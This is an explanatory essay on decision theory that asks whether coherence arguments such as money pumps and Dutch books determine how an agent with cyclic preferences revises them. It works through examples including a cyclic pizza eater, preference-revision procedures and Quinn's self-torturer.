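# Whether coherence theorems determine how an agent resolves inconsistent preferences

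## What coherence arguments require and what they leave open

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. An agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, or possibly a machine. According to expected utility theory, the standard account, a rational agent's preferences are consistent enough that a single numerical scale can represent them all. Coherence arguments are a well-known defence of this account. Their common claim is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will, in some possible situation, end up worse off by its own standards than it needed to.

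Coherence arguments are objections to a combination of attitudes. An agent who accepts such an objection still has to decide which attitude to change. Depending on that decision, the agent may come to care more about something it cared about only slightly, or stop caring about it altogether.

### Preferences and the four axioms

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option over another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a subjective, comparative evaluation. The options may be guaranteed outcomes or lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

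In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines strict preference, indifference and preferential gaps using one relation, "at least as preferred as", written $\succsim$. An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written $X \succ Y$, if $X \succsim Y$ holds and $Y \succsim X$ does not. It is indifferent if both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap, and the two options are incomparable for it. For example, someone might find an apple and an orange too different to rank. Indifference and a gap can look alike from outside, since in either case the agent might pick either fruit. The usual test is to improve one option slightly, such as by adding a penny to the apple. An indifferent agent will then prefer the apple, but an agent with a gap may still be unable to rank the two.

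Expected utility theory follows from four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$. There are no gaps.
2. Transitivity: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
3. Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefers a lottery with chance p of X and otherwise Z to a lottery with chance p of Y and otherwise Z.
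4. Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then the agent prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z.

Gustafsson's examples show that people can break each of these for understandable reasons. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste may be unable to tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, yet prefer three to one, which breaks transitivity. Someone else may prefer a sure million dollars to an even chance of three million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of three million to a two-in-three chance of one million. Mixing a one-in-three chance of nothing into both of the original options produces the later two, so independence rules out the switch. And a person may prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death for the extra bar, which breaks continuity.

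John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the central theorem in their 1940s book on game theory. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u that gives every outcome o a number, its utility, such that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_{o} p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_{o} p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $p_X(o)$ is the probability of o in lottery X. In words, the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The preferences fix u except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as with temperature scales.

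One can derive an agent's utilities from preferences it already has. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and a lottery that yields the best outcome with chance p and the worst otherwise. If the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utilities can represent its preferences, because u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A). The theorem gives no method for resolving this cycle.

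This is a representation theorem, which shows that a utility function exists if the axioms hold. It does not involve exploiters or losses, so turning the axioms into advice requires a further claim that agents who violate them lose something. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by the researcher Katja Grace, states this claim in general form: an entity that does not adhere to the axioms is "susceptible to losing things that it values". Many writers on AI call results of this kind coherence theorems, though others dispute whether any theorem proves the claim in full.

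### Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited Norman Dalkey with it. Their Mr. S. prefers a full professorship at 5,000 dollars to an associate professorship at 5,500, prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at 6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The head of department charges him 25 dollars to move from assistant to associate professor and another 25 to move from associate to full professor. Mr. S. would then accept a move back to assistant professor, which would leave him where he started but 50 dollars poorer.

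An agent that foresees the whole series of offers can defeat this version by refusing a trade partway through. Gustafsson therefore puts the offers in a different order. The agent holds A, and it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It is first offered the chance to pay a small fee and keep A for good. If it declines, it may swap A for B, and if it declines again, it may swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee, so the agent pays if the fee is small enough, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

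The argument needs premises about rationality as well as the three preferences. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. Another, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that if a combination of preferences forces an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, then rationality rules out that combination in every situation. The argument therefore applies however rare scheming heads of department are, and its target is the combination of preferences. Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he gives a slightly weaker argument, in which the exploiter collects a fixed payment while running an arbitrarily small risk of having to give something up.

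The Dutch book argument is the counterpart for probabilities of the money pump argument for preferences. It treats an agent's probability for an event as the price at which the agent will buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together guarantee the agent a loss. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey noted in an essay published in 1931 that agents whose probabilities break the laws of probability are open to a Dutch book, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the argument independently in the same decade.

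The lost money should probably carry little weight. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who says that there aren't many sneaky Dutchmen around and you can always refuse to deal with one, but that if you are open to a Dutch book then you hold "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". On this view the loss is a symptom of the contradiction. Levy is less sure that cyclic preferences involve an underlying fault. An agent whose pairwise preferences form a cycle may still choose contentedly when all three options are available, because its preferences between pairs need not determine what it prefers among three. That is a good reply to Levy's target, an argument about a single three-way choice, but it has less force against Gustafsson's sequence, where the agent only has to compare two things at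 a time.

### A forbidden combination

If the argument succeeds and the agent must remove the cycle, the philosopher John Broome's account of rational requirements helps explain what follows. Take someone who believes they ought to see a doctor. On a "narrow-scope" reading, because they have this belief, rationality requires them to intend to go. On Broome's "wide-scope" reading, rationality requires the whole conditional, that if they believe they ought to go, they intend to go. They can meet the wide-scope requirement by forming the intention or by giving up the belief.

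Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turn this into set theory. Everything an agent believes, prefers and intends at one time makes up a set C. A consistency requirement names a forbidden set F, and the agent satisfies it so long as C does not contain the whole of F. For the cycle,

$$F = \{A \succ B,\; B \succ C,\; C \succ A\}$$

and losing any one member is enough. If the agent must also finish with a complete ranking, it has even more room. There are thirteen complete and transitive rankings of three options, counting ties, and indifference among all three is one of them. The axioms favour none of the thirteen.

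Dietrich and colleagues call it uncontroversial that the main requirements of choice theory have wide scope. The cycle shows why a narrow reading of transitivity would fail. On that reading, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. But the agent in the cycle also prefers C to A. By the same rule, it must prefer B to A because it prefers B to C and C to A, and it must prefer C to B because it prefers C to A and A to B. An agent that met all three requirements would have the same cycle in reverse.

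The agent may also be unable to remove the inconsistency by reasoning. Broome understands reasoning as a conscious process in which some attitudes lead you to form a new one. Dietrich and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning can never guarantee that an agent meets a consistency requirement, because it only adds attitudes, and a set that contains F still contains F after you add to it. If an agent with the cycle applies transitivity to A over B and B over C, it acquires A over C but keeps C over A. Filling gaps in a ranking can also create an inconsistency. Suppose an agent prefers Y to Z and Z to X but has no view on X and Y. If it adopts the rule "prefer X to Y", it completes its ranking but creates a cycle.

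Some process other than Broome's kind of reasoning must therefore remove the attitude. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that a person might reason away the grounds for an attitude, so that the attitude fades by itself, or that old attitudes may lapse once new ones conflict with them. Formal theories of belief revision allow outright removal, but some leave the agent free to choose which attitude to remove. Dietrich and colleagues mention this difficulty and set it aside.

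Niko Kolodny, Broome's main critic on this point, thinks the wide-scope account is wrong to treat both ways of resolving the conflict as equally rational. The person who believes they ought to see a doctor can reason from that belief to an intention to go, but reasoning from "I don't intend to go" to "so I needn't" looks like rationalisation. Kolodny concludes that the requirements of rationality have narrow scope and govern how people change their minds, whereas Broome's requirements apply to a state of mind at a moment. A defender of Broome can grant that one resolution is better but deny that the demand for consistency alone makes it better.

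Kolodny's asymmetry is harder to find among preferences. A belief about what you ought to do is a ground for intending to do it, but the three preferences in a cycle are attitudes of the same type, and nothing in their form makes any of them a ground for the others. Telling them apart requires knowing why the agent holds each one.

### Preferences and the concerns behind them

A concern is something an agent cares about that contributes to many of its preferences, such as taste, health or a friend's comfort. The coffee drinker from earlier could have a second concern, limiting sugar, which matters only when two cups taste the same. If A, B and C are cups with one, two and three lumps of sugar, the drinker can't taste the difference between A and B, so prefers A, which has less sugar. The drinker prefers B to C for the same reason. But the drinker can taste the difference between A and C,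 and prefers C because it is sweeter. Gustafsson gives this as an example of a cycle.

Two of the three preferences here come from the weaker concern, the wish to cut down on sugar. A repair that changes just one preference can therefore let that wish determine the whole ranking. If the drinker reverses the preference for C over A, they always choose the cup with less sugar. If they instead rank sweeter cups higher, the wish to cut down on sugar no longer decides any of the preferences. Both rankings are consistent.

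"Weak" can mean two things, and they behave differently. A concern may have a small weight. Suppose an agent's utility function is

$$u(o) = t(o) + 0.01\,f(o)$$

where t measures its own pleasure and f a friend's comfort. The friend's term will seldom decide a choice, but a large enough gain for the friend outweighs a modest loss of pleasure. Alternatively, a concern may decide only near-ties, as the wish for less sugar does. Once the drinker can taste a difference, that wish counts for nothing, however many lumps are at stake. An agent that ranks options by a weighted sum cannot have a cycle, because the sums are ordinary numbers. A rule for near-ties can produce one, since several steps that are each too small to taste may add up to a step that isn't.

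### Three questions for every case

An apparent cycle may come from a careless description of the options, in which case the agent need not change any preference. The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that a description must include "everything that matters to the agent". Levy discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. If staying at home counts as a different option in each case, the cycle disappears and Maurice keeps all his preferences. Broome also saw that this move has a limit. If any difference in context made a new option, nobody could have cyclic preferences, and the requirement to avoid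 them would rule nothing out.

An agent may not fix its preferences even when they are really inconsistent. According to AI Impacts, the threat of loss leads an agent to change itself only if the agent can detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of loss moves the agent towards coherence. The agent might instead conclude that losing the money is fine because each exchange that led to the loss was good. Grace thinks there is generally some pressure towards coherence, but that it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

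Grace hypothesizes that agents that become coherent will tend to resemble their old selves with fewer conflicts among their preferences. For example, a creature that is indifferent about buying a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on exactly twelve than develop a wish to ride a dolphin. This sounds right, but it is a guess about how minds change, and both outcomes are compatible with the axioms.

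Repairing the inconsistency may erase, keep or strengthen the weak concern. Overall resemblance to the agent's former self does little to protect it. If the concern decides one preference in a thousand, an agent that loses it still agrees with its former self about the other 999.

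## Which preference gives way in a cycle of three pizzas

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines an eater who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The eater is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The eater then accepts two free swaps, first pineapple for onion and then onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

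Only one of the swaps costs anything, so two of the three preferences can be very weak. If the eater wouldn't pay a penny for pineapple over mushroom, the seller can charge for a different swap. Yudkowsky grants that someone's preference might be real but worth less than a penny, and suggests thinking of a stronger one, such as not wanting your house to burn down. That is a fair way to explain the argument, but an eater whose preferences are all weak loses very little money by keeping the cycle.

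Yudkowsky writes, "We haven't said how I ought to sort out my inconsistent preferences." He claims only that some alternative must be better than paying to go in circles, and any consistent ranking would be enough. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) makes a similar point about AI models, that eliminating a model's axiom violations makes its choices consistent without specifying which utility function it should have.

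### What the eater can change

The smallest repair reverses one preference, and there are three ways to do it:

| Preference the eater reverses | New ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| mushroom over onion | onion, pineapple, mushroom |
| onion over pineapple | pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| pineapple over mushroom | mushroom, onion, pineapple |

Each pizza is the favourite in one row. The other three strict rankings each reverse two preferences, so a rule of changing as few preferences as possible narrows the six rankings to three, but no further. Every pizza beats one rival and loses to the other, and the eater's pairwise rankings contain nothing else that could break the symmetry. The strength of each preference might break it, but the rankings don't include that information.

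The eater could also become indifferent among all three pizzas, which stops the loss but removes every preference in the cycle. Turning just one preference into a tie isn't enough, because an eater who is indifferent between mushroom and onion but prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom still violates transitivity.

Withdrawing a comparison may have the same effect as reversing it. Suppose the eater stops preferring mushroom to onion and tries to have no view about the two. They still prefer onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, so transitivity commits them to onion over mushroom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists tolerate gaps in a ranking so long as the agent could fill them without breaking requirements such as transitivity. This eater could fill the gap only by preferring onion to mushroom, the reverse of the preference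 they withdrew. To leave the matter open, they must also withdraw a second comparison.

### Describing the pizzas more finely

An eater who wants to keep all three preferences can deny that they form a cycle, as Broome's Maurice did by counting a cowardly stay at home as a separate option. The eater can likewise split mushroom pizza in two. Write $M_O$ for mushroom when the alternative is onion and $M_P$ for mushroom when the alternative is pineapple. Then

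$$M_O \succ O \succ P \succ M_P$$

and the cycle has gone. So has the complaint about the penny. The eater began with $M_P$, the worst thing on the list, and ended with $M_O$, the best, which seems well worth a penny.

Counting an option as a different one whenever its alternative changes makes consistency too easy to achieve. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options, Herb is consistent. Broome wanted to rule out this kind of result.

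Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks cowardice is such a difference. But this rule goes beyond consistency, because applying it requires judging which individual preferences are rational. Filipović thinks it is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To apply the rule, we must already know whether feeling silly makes it rational to treat staying home after that refusal differently from staying home otherwise, which is the question the rule was meant to answer.

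The philosopher James Dreier tried to settle the matter by looking to the agent's own attitudes. Under his test, as Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Maurice really does care about what he turned down if he would prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to mountaineering, even though nobody can offer him that choice. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason: she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She would still rather go mountaineering than stay at home, whatever the alternative, so she fails the test even though her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every pairing, but then an agent would have to settle a great many choices that can never arise.

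Mamou concludes that standard decision theory takes the description of outcomes as given and doesn't address whether it is legitimate. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required only in some domains. On either view, the pizza eater's case depends on whether turning down onion really makes mushroom better for them. If it does, they had no cycle and can keep all their concerns. If they are like Herb, a finer description only hides the problem.

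### Settling comparisons one at a time

Suppose there really is a cycle, and the eater considers the comparisons one at a time, in whatever order they come up, accepting each one if it fits those already accepted. Any two of the three preferences are consistent with each other, so the eater keeps the first two and reverses the third. If mushroom against onion comes up last, the eater ends with onion on top. If onion against pineapple comes up last, they end with pineapple on top. The favourite is always the pizza that lost the discarded comparison, and the pizza that won it ends up at the bottom.

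Committees have a well-known version of this problem, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century. Three voters rank the pizzas as follows:

- Ann: onion, pineapple, mushroom
- Ben: pineapple, mushroom, onion
- Cat: mushroom, onion, pineapple

Each voter is consistent, but majorities of two to one prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If the committee votes on two pizzas and then puts the winner against the third, the third pizza always wins. So a chair who likes onion will start with pineapple against mushroom. Pineapple wins, then onion beats pineapple, and the committee never votes on mushroom against onion, the one vote onion would lose. An eater who considers mushroom against onion last also ends with onion, but the eater has considered the preference for mushroom and overruled it.

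In 1973 the economist Charles Plott proposed a condition that rules out such effects. Let C(S) be what an agent chooses from a set S. Choice is path independent if, for any sets S and T,

$$C(S \cup T) = C\big(C(S) \cup C(T)\big)$$

Under this condition, choosing from each part and then between the winners gives the same result as choosing from everything at once. The cyclic eater violates it, because choosing first between onion and pineapple leads to mushroom, choosing first between pineapple and mushroom leads to onion, and the eater's choice from all three pizzas can't match both. *Rational choice*, a philosophy paper, bases its definition of rationality on a similar idea, that any outcome an agent could reach through a sequence of decisions must be one it would have chosen directly. The paper infers that someone could talk any irrational agent out of its own preferences.

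Once the eater has a consistent ranking, their choices are path independent, so the order of the menu doesn't change what they pick. This is true of all three rankings in the table. Plott's condition applies to choices made with a given set of preferences, but the order of discovery affected the eater earlier, while they were still forming those preferences.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

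Logicians have studied repairs of this kind by adapting a theory of belief change that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Its guiding idea is that an agent who learns something that contradicts its beliefs should accept the new information and give up no more of its old beliefs than it has to.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, apply this idea to preferences, and their opening example has the same structure as the pizzas. The eater starts with the ranking onion, pineapple, mushroom, and then accepts on good authority that mushroom is better than onion. The eater must keep this new preference, so they have to give up either onion over pineapple or pineapple over mushroom. Onion can therefore no longer be the favourite, as it would be under the first-come rule, which protects old preferences against new ones.

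To choose between the two old preferences, Haret and Wallner add a ranking of the comparisons. This corresponds to what writers on belief change call entrenchment, which is how reluctant an agent is to give something up. The procedure starts with the new preference and adds every old one that doesn't conflict with it. It then goes through the rest from most to least entrenched, adding each unless it would complete a cycle. If onion over pineapple is more entrenched, the eater ends up ranking the pizzas mushroom, onion, pineapple. If pineapple over mushroom is more entrenched, the ranking is pineapple, mushroom, onion. If they are equally entrenched, the procedure drops both, and the eater keeps only mushroom over onion.

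Haret and Wallner prove that any method of revision that meets four conditions works as if some ranking of comparisons guided it, provided that successive pieces of new information don't interfere with each other in a certain way. They say they aim to make the choice coherent, not to identify the right one. Their theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's in showing that a ranking exists without supplying one. The eater has to supply the ranking of comparisons, which must itself be free of cycles.

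The procedure doesn't always drop the least entrenched preference. Suppose the eater's original ranking also has olive pizza at the bottom, and that onion over pineapple is the most entrenched comparison, followed by pineapple over mushroom and then mushroom over olive. If the eater learns that olive is better than onion, the procedure keeps the two more entrenched comparisons and drops mushroom over olive. If the eater instead learns that olive and mushroom are both better than onion, the procedure keeps onion over pineapple and so has to drop pineapple over mushroom. With that comparison gone, mushroom over olive no longer creates a cycle, and the procedure keeps it.

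### Several smallest changes

One way to choose which preferences to drop is to make the change that removes the fewest. Alechina, Liu and Logan study this approach in *Efficient minimal preference change*. In their example, Alice ranks apple first, then pear, orange and banana. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and now prefers banana to apple. She has to drop her preference for apple over banana, but she also has to drop others, because she could derive it again from apple over pear and pear over banana, or from apple over orange and orange over banana. Removing a preference along with enough others that it can't be derived again is called contraction.

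Alechina and colleagues give two smallest contractions. Alice can drop both of the other preferences that put something above banana, or both of the others that put apple above something. Each contraction removes three preferences, including apple over banana. Their algorithm chooses the first, and they remark that for a single contraction the choice doesn't matter, because both remove the same number of preferences. But the choice does affect which fruit is Alice's favourite once she adds banana over apple. It is banana after the first contraction and pear after the second.

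There are more possibilities. Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, call a contraction minimal if no smaller part of it would do the job, and list four for a ranking with the same shape as Alice's. Adding banana over apple to each gives these results:

| What Alice drops besides apple over banana | Her ranking afterwards |
|---|---|
| pear over banana, orange over banana | banana, apple, pear, orange |
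| apple over pear, apple over orange | pear, orange, banana, apple |
| apple over pear, orange over banana | pear, banana, apple, orange |
| apple over orange, pear over banana, pear over orange | orange, banana, apple, pear |

The first three rows remove equally few preferences by Alechina and colleagues' count. The last row removes one more, but Alice couldn't restore any of the preferences it removes without bringing back apple over banana. So any fruit except apple can end up as her favourite, even though she has learned only about bananas and apples.

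A cautious agent might refuse to choose between the contractions and drop every preference that any of them drops. Mindolin and Chomicki call this meet contraction. In Alice's case, it removes all six of her old preferences, including pear over orange, which has nothing to do with her news. The 2010 version of their paper also lets the user name preferences that must survive, however minor. If Alice protects pear over orange, she rules out the last row but leaves the other three.

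Giving up preferences one at a time can also remove more of them than necessary. Alechina and colleagues consider an agent with three options who must give up preferring the best to the worst and the best to the middle one. Dropping those two preferences is enough, but their algorithm, applied first to best over worst and then to best over middle, also drops middle over worst. Avoiding such losses requires looking ahead to later removals. They prove that finding the smallest contraction for a whole set of preferences is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case.

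### When the order helps a weak concern

In the coffee drinker's cycle, two of the three preferences came from wanting less sugar. Price can do the same for a pizza eater who chooses by taste and uses price only to settle near-ties. Suppose the eater can taste that mushroom is better than onion but can't tell pineapple from either, and that onion is the cheapest and mushroom the most expensive. The eater then prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom because of price, and mushroom to onion because of taste.

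Under the first-come rule, the eater always keeps at least one of the two price preferences. If the taste comparison comes last, as it does in two of the six possible orders, the eater reverses it and from then on always takes the cheapest pizza. In the other four orders, the eater keeps only one price preference. Haret and Wallner's procedure removes both price preferences if mushroom over onion arrives as the new preference and the two price preferences are equally entrenched.

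A concern that supplies only one preference has different odds of surviving. Mamou recounts Amartya Sen's example of a guest who prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. Under the first-come rule, the guest drops the polite preference if the comparison between the two apples comes last, and otherwise keeps it. A rule that favours new preferences reverses this, so a guest who makes that comparison last keeps the polite preference.

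Early comparisons matter more on longer menus. Suppose a menu has ten pizzas, each slightly more expensive and slightly tastier than the one before, and the eater can taste a difference of two steps but not of one. Of the 45 pairs, the eater would choose by price in the nine pairs of neighbours and by taste in the other 36. An eater who reads down the menu in order of price, comparing each pizza with the next, settles the nine neighbouring pairs first. Transitivity then requires them to prefer the cheaper pizza in the other 36 pairs too, including the cheapest over the tastiest. If the eater instead starts with those 36 pairs, they prefer the tastier pizza in all of them. They can then prefer the cheaper pizza in at most five of the nine neighbouring pairs, because two such preferences in a row would contradict a taste preference they have already accepted.

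## How the self-torturer can avoid the loss without changing a preference

The eater with ten pizzas got into difficulty because steps too small to taste add up to one that is easy to taste. The best-known puzzle of this kind is about pain. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990) describes a medical device that passes electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each setting adds too little current for the wearer to feel the difference. A man agrees to wear the device, starting at 0. Each week he may first try out any settings he likes, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He must then either leave it there or move it up one setting, and each move up earns him $10,000. He can never move it down. White (2017) quotes the terms in full.

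At the last setting he has earned ten million dollars, but he is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one below it, because it feels the same and pays more, but he also prefers the first setting to the last, so his preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings. Quinn thought these preferences were natural in the man's situation and refused to dismiss them as irrational just because they break transitivity. He advised the man to pick an acceptable stopping point and stick to it, which would leave every preference unchanged.

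The weak concern here is the man's concern about the pain that a single step adds. It is too weak ever to determine his preference between neighbouring settings, even though the pain added by a thousand steps outweighs a fortune.

### One set of preferences, three outcomes

A dial with settings 0, 1 and 2 is enough to show how much depends on the man's way of choosing. Suppose

$$1 \succ 0, \qquad 2 \succ 1, \qquad 0 \succ 2$$

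where each option includes the money that goes with it. He starts at 0 and can stay or move to 1. From 1 he can stay or move to 2.

A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one he would ever make. He moves to setting 1 because he prefers 1 to 0, then to 2 because he prefers 2 to 1, and is then stuck with a setting he likes less than the one he started from.

A sophisticated chooser works out what he would do later and chooses accordingly now, a method known as backward induction. Gustafsson traces the method to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to the economist Robert Strotz's work in the 1950s, and the name "sophisticated choice" to later work by Robert Pollak and Peter Hammond. The self-torturer sees that at 1 he would go on to 2. Moving to 1 would therefore lead to 2, and he prefers 0 to 2, so he stays at 0.

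A resolute chooser makes a plan and carries it out, even where he would have chosen differently without the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute self-torturer can plan to move to 1 and stop there, and then carry out that plan.

Pollak and Hammond also described a naive chooser, who picks an attractive plan without asking whether he will keep to it. A naive self-torturer may start with the same plan as the resolute one. But at setting 1 he reconsiders his options, prefers setting 2, and ends up at the same setting as the myopic chooser.

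The man has the same three preferences in each case, but he ends at 0, 1 or 2 depending on how he chooses. Wherever he ends up, he could have had something he prefers, because his preferences form a cycle. The sophisticated chooser, for example, turns down $10,000 for a step he couldn't have felt. But sophisticated and resolute choice both prevent him from finishing worse off than he began, which is the loss that makes the puzzle vivid.

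Sophisticated choice can also make the outcome depend on settings that the man will never use. Suppose the dial also has a setting 3, and he prefers each setting to the one just below it but prefers any setting to one that is two or three steps higher. At 2 he would move on to 3. At 1 he would therefore stop, because moving on means ending at 3. So at 0 he moves to 1, confident that he will stay there, and is $10,000 richer than he would be without the extra setting. On the full dial, suppose he prefers the higher of two settings, for the money, when they are fewer than 300 apart, and otherwise prefers the lower, to avoid the pain. Reasoning back from 1,000, he would stop at 700, at 400 or at 100 if he got there, so he moves from 0 to 100 and keeps a million dollars. If the dial ended at 900, he would never leave 0.

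The resolute chooser needs a reason to aim for 1 in particular, and his preferences between pairs don't provide one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, calls a cycle benign if the agent can still judge some option worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if no option is. McClennen assumes that there is always something worth choosing. Gustafsson considers a rule for choosing from cycles that permits an option unless some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Under that rule, 0, 1 and 2 are all permissible, so the resolute chooser could just as well plan to go to 2, and he has to judge for himself which stopping point is acceptable.

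### Keeping to the plan

When the man reaches 1, his plan is to stop there, but he prefers 2. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to follow the plan against that preference, since a person's overall preferences already reflect everything they care about. A defender of resolute choice could answer that the plan allowed the man to do better than 0. According to Gustafsson, that was a good reason to adopt the plan, but it no longer applies once he reaches 1. He can't go back to 0, and the only alternative to stopping is 2, which he prefers.

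On McClennen's own account, adopting a plan affects how the agent evaluates later options, so when the man gets to 1, he really does think it better to stop. This removes the conflict by changing a preference. The man now prefers 1 to both 0 and 2, and 0 to 2, so his preferences are consistent for as long as the plan lasts. Gustafsson points out that if agents must take on new preferences to escape a money pump, that counts against the old ones.

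The man might instead care about keeping to his plans. Then moving to 2 after planning to stop is a different option from 2 by itself, and a worse one, much as mushroom pizza became two options for the eater who wanted to keep all three preferences. Gustafsson objects that a past decision gives nobody a reason to prefer anything now. He acknowledges that this substantially restricts what people may care about, and that a purely formal decision theory wouldn't contain such a restriction. Many people do seem to care about sticking to their decisions. If that is a concern like any other, a self-torturer who has it never had cyclic preferences.

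Gustafsson argues that if adopting a plan makes it impossible to deviate, the self-torturer has an option that the original problem didn't include, which is to lock the dial at 1, just as Odysseus had the option of being tied to the mast when he sailed past the Sirens. Rabinowicz doesn't think that planning changes the problem in this way, because a resolute agent still has to decide at every step whether to carry on. But he regards resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have in different degrees and can improve with training. He thinks it is good to have but that rationality doesn't require it.

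Rabinowicz therefore suggests a compromise, under which an agent considers only the plans he expects to carry out. A self-torturer who trusts himself to stop at 1 can plan to do so. One who doesn't is effectively choosing between 0 and 2, and should stay at 0. This seems more sensible than either strict policy, and it means that two people with the same preferences can rightly act differently because one has more willpower.

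### Money pumps for people who look ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences in general. It does protect them in the standard money pump, where refusing a trade ends the series. Rabinowicz shows that an agent who uses backward induction never ends such a series with something he likes less than what he started with.

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works anyway, using a persistent exploiter. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) gives a version with a single payment. To apply it to the self-torturer, suppose that the device's owner can set the dial anywhere. In each of three rounds, the owner offers the next swap in the man's cycle: from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 back to 0 for a small fee. If the man refuses, the owner makes the same offer in the next round. Suppose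 also that the man still prefers being at 0 but poorer by the fee, written $0^-$, to being at 2. The table shows where he will finish, given what he would do in any later rounds.

| Round | Setting before the offer | Final result if he accepts | Final result if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | $0^-$ | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | $0^-$ | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | $0^-$ | 2 |

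In round 3 he accepts whatever the setting, because each swap gives him something he prefers and no more offers follow. He knows this in round 2. If the dial is at 1 and he accepts, it goes to 2, and he will then pay to return to 0, which leaves him with $0^-$. If he refuses, it stays at 1, and he will then move to 2. He prefers $0^-$ to 2, so he accepts. By the same reasoning, he would accept in round 2 if the dial were at 0. So in round 1 accepting leads to $0^-$ and refusing leads to 2, and he accepts again. He makes all three swaps and pays the fee, though he could have stayed at 0 for free by refusing three times.

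Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of rounds and a cycle of any length, provided the fees never reverse a preference. At every point the agent chooses between making some number of further swaps and making one more than that, and he always prefers the result of the extra swap.

The weak point is that the man has to predict how he would behave after a mistake. If a rational man accepts every offer, a man who refuses in round 1 has evidence that he isn't rational, and may doubt that he will choose well in rounds 2 and 3. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem with the pump in which the agent pays at the start to keep what it already has. This pump works on the self-torturer even if the dial never goes down. The owner first offers to lock the dial at 0 for a small fee. If the man declines, the owner offers to lock it at 2, and if he declines that too, at 1. Once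 the man accepts an offer, the owner makes no more.

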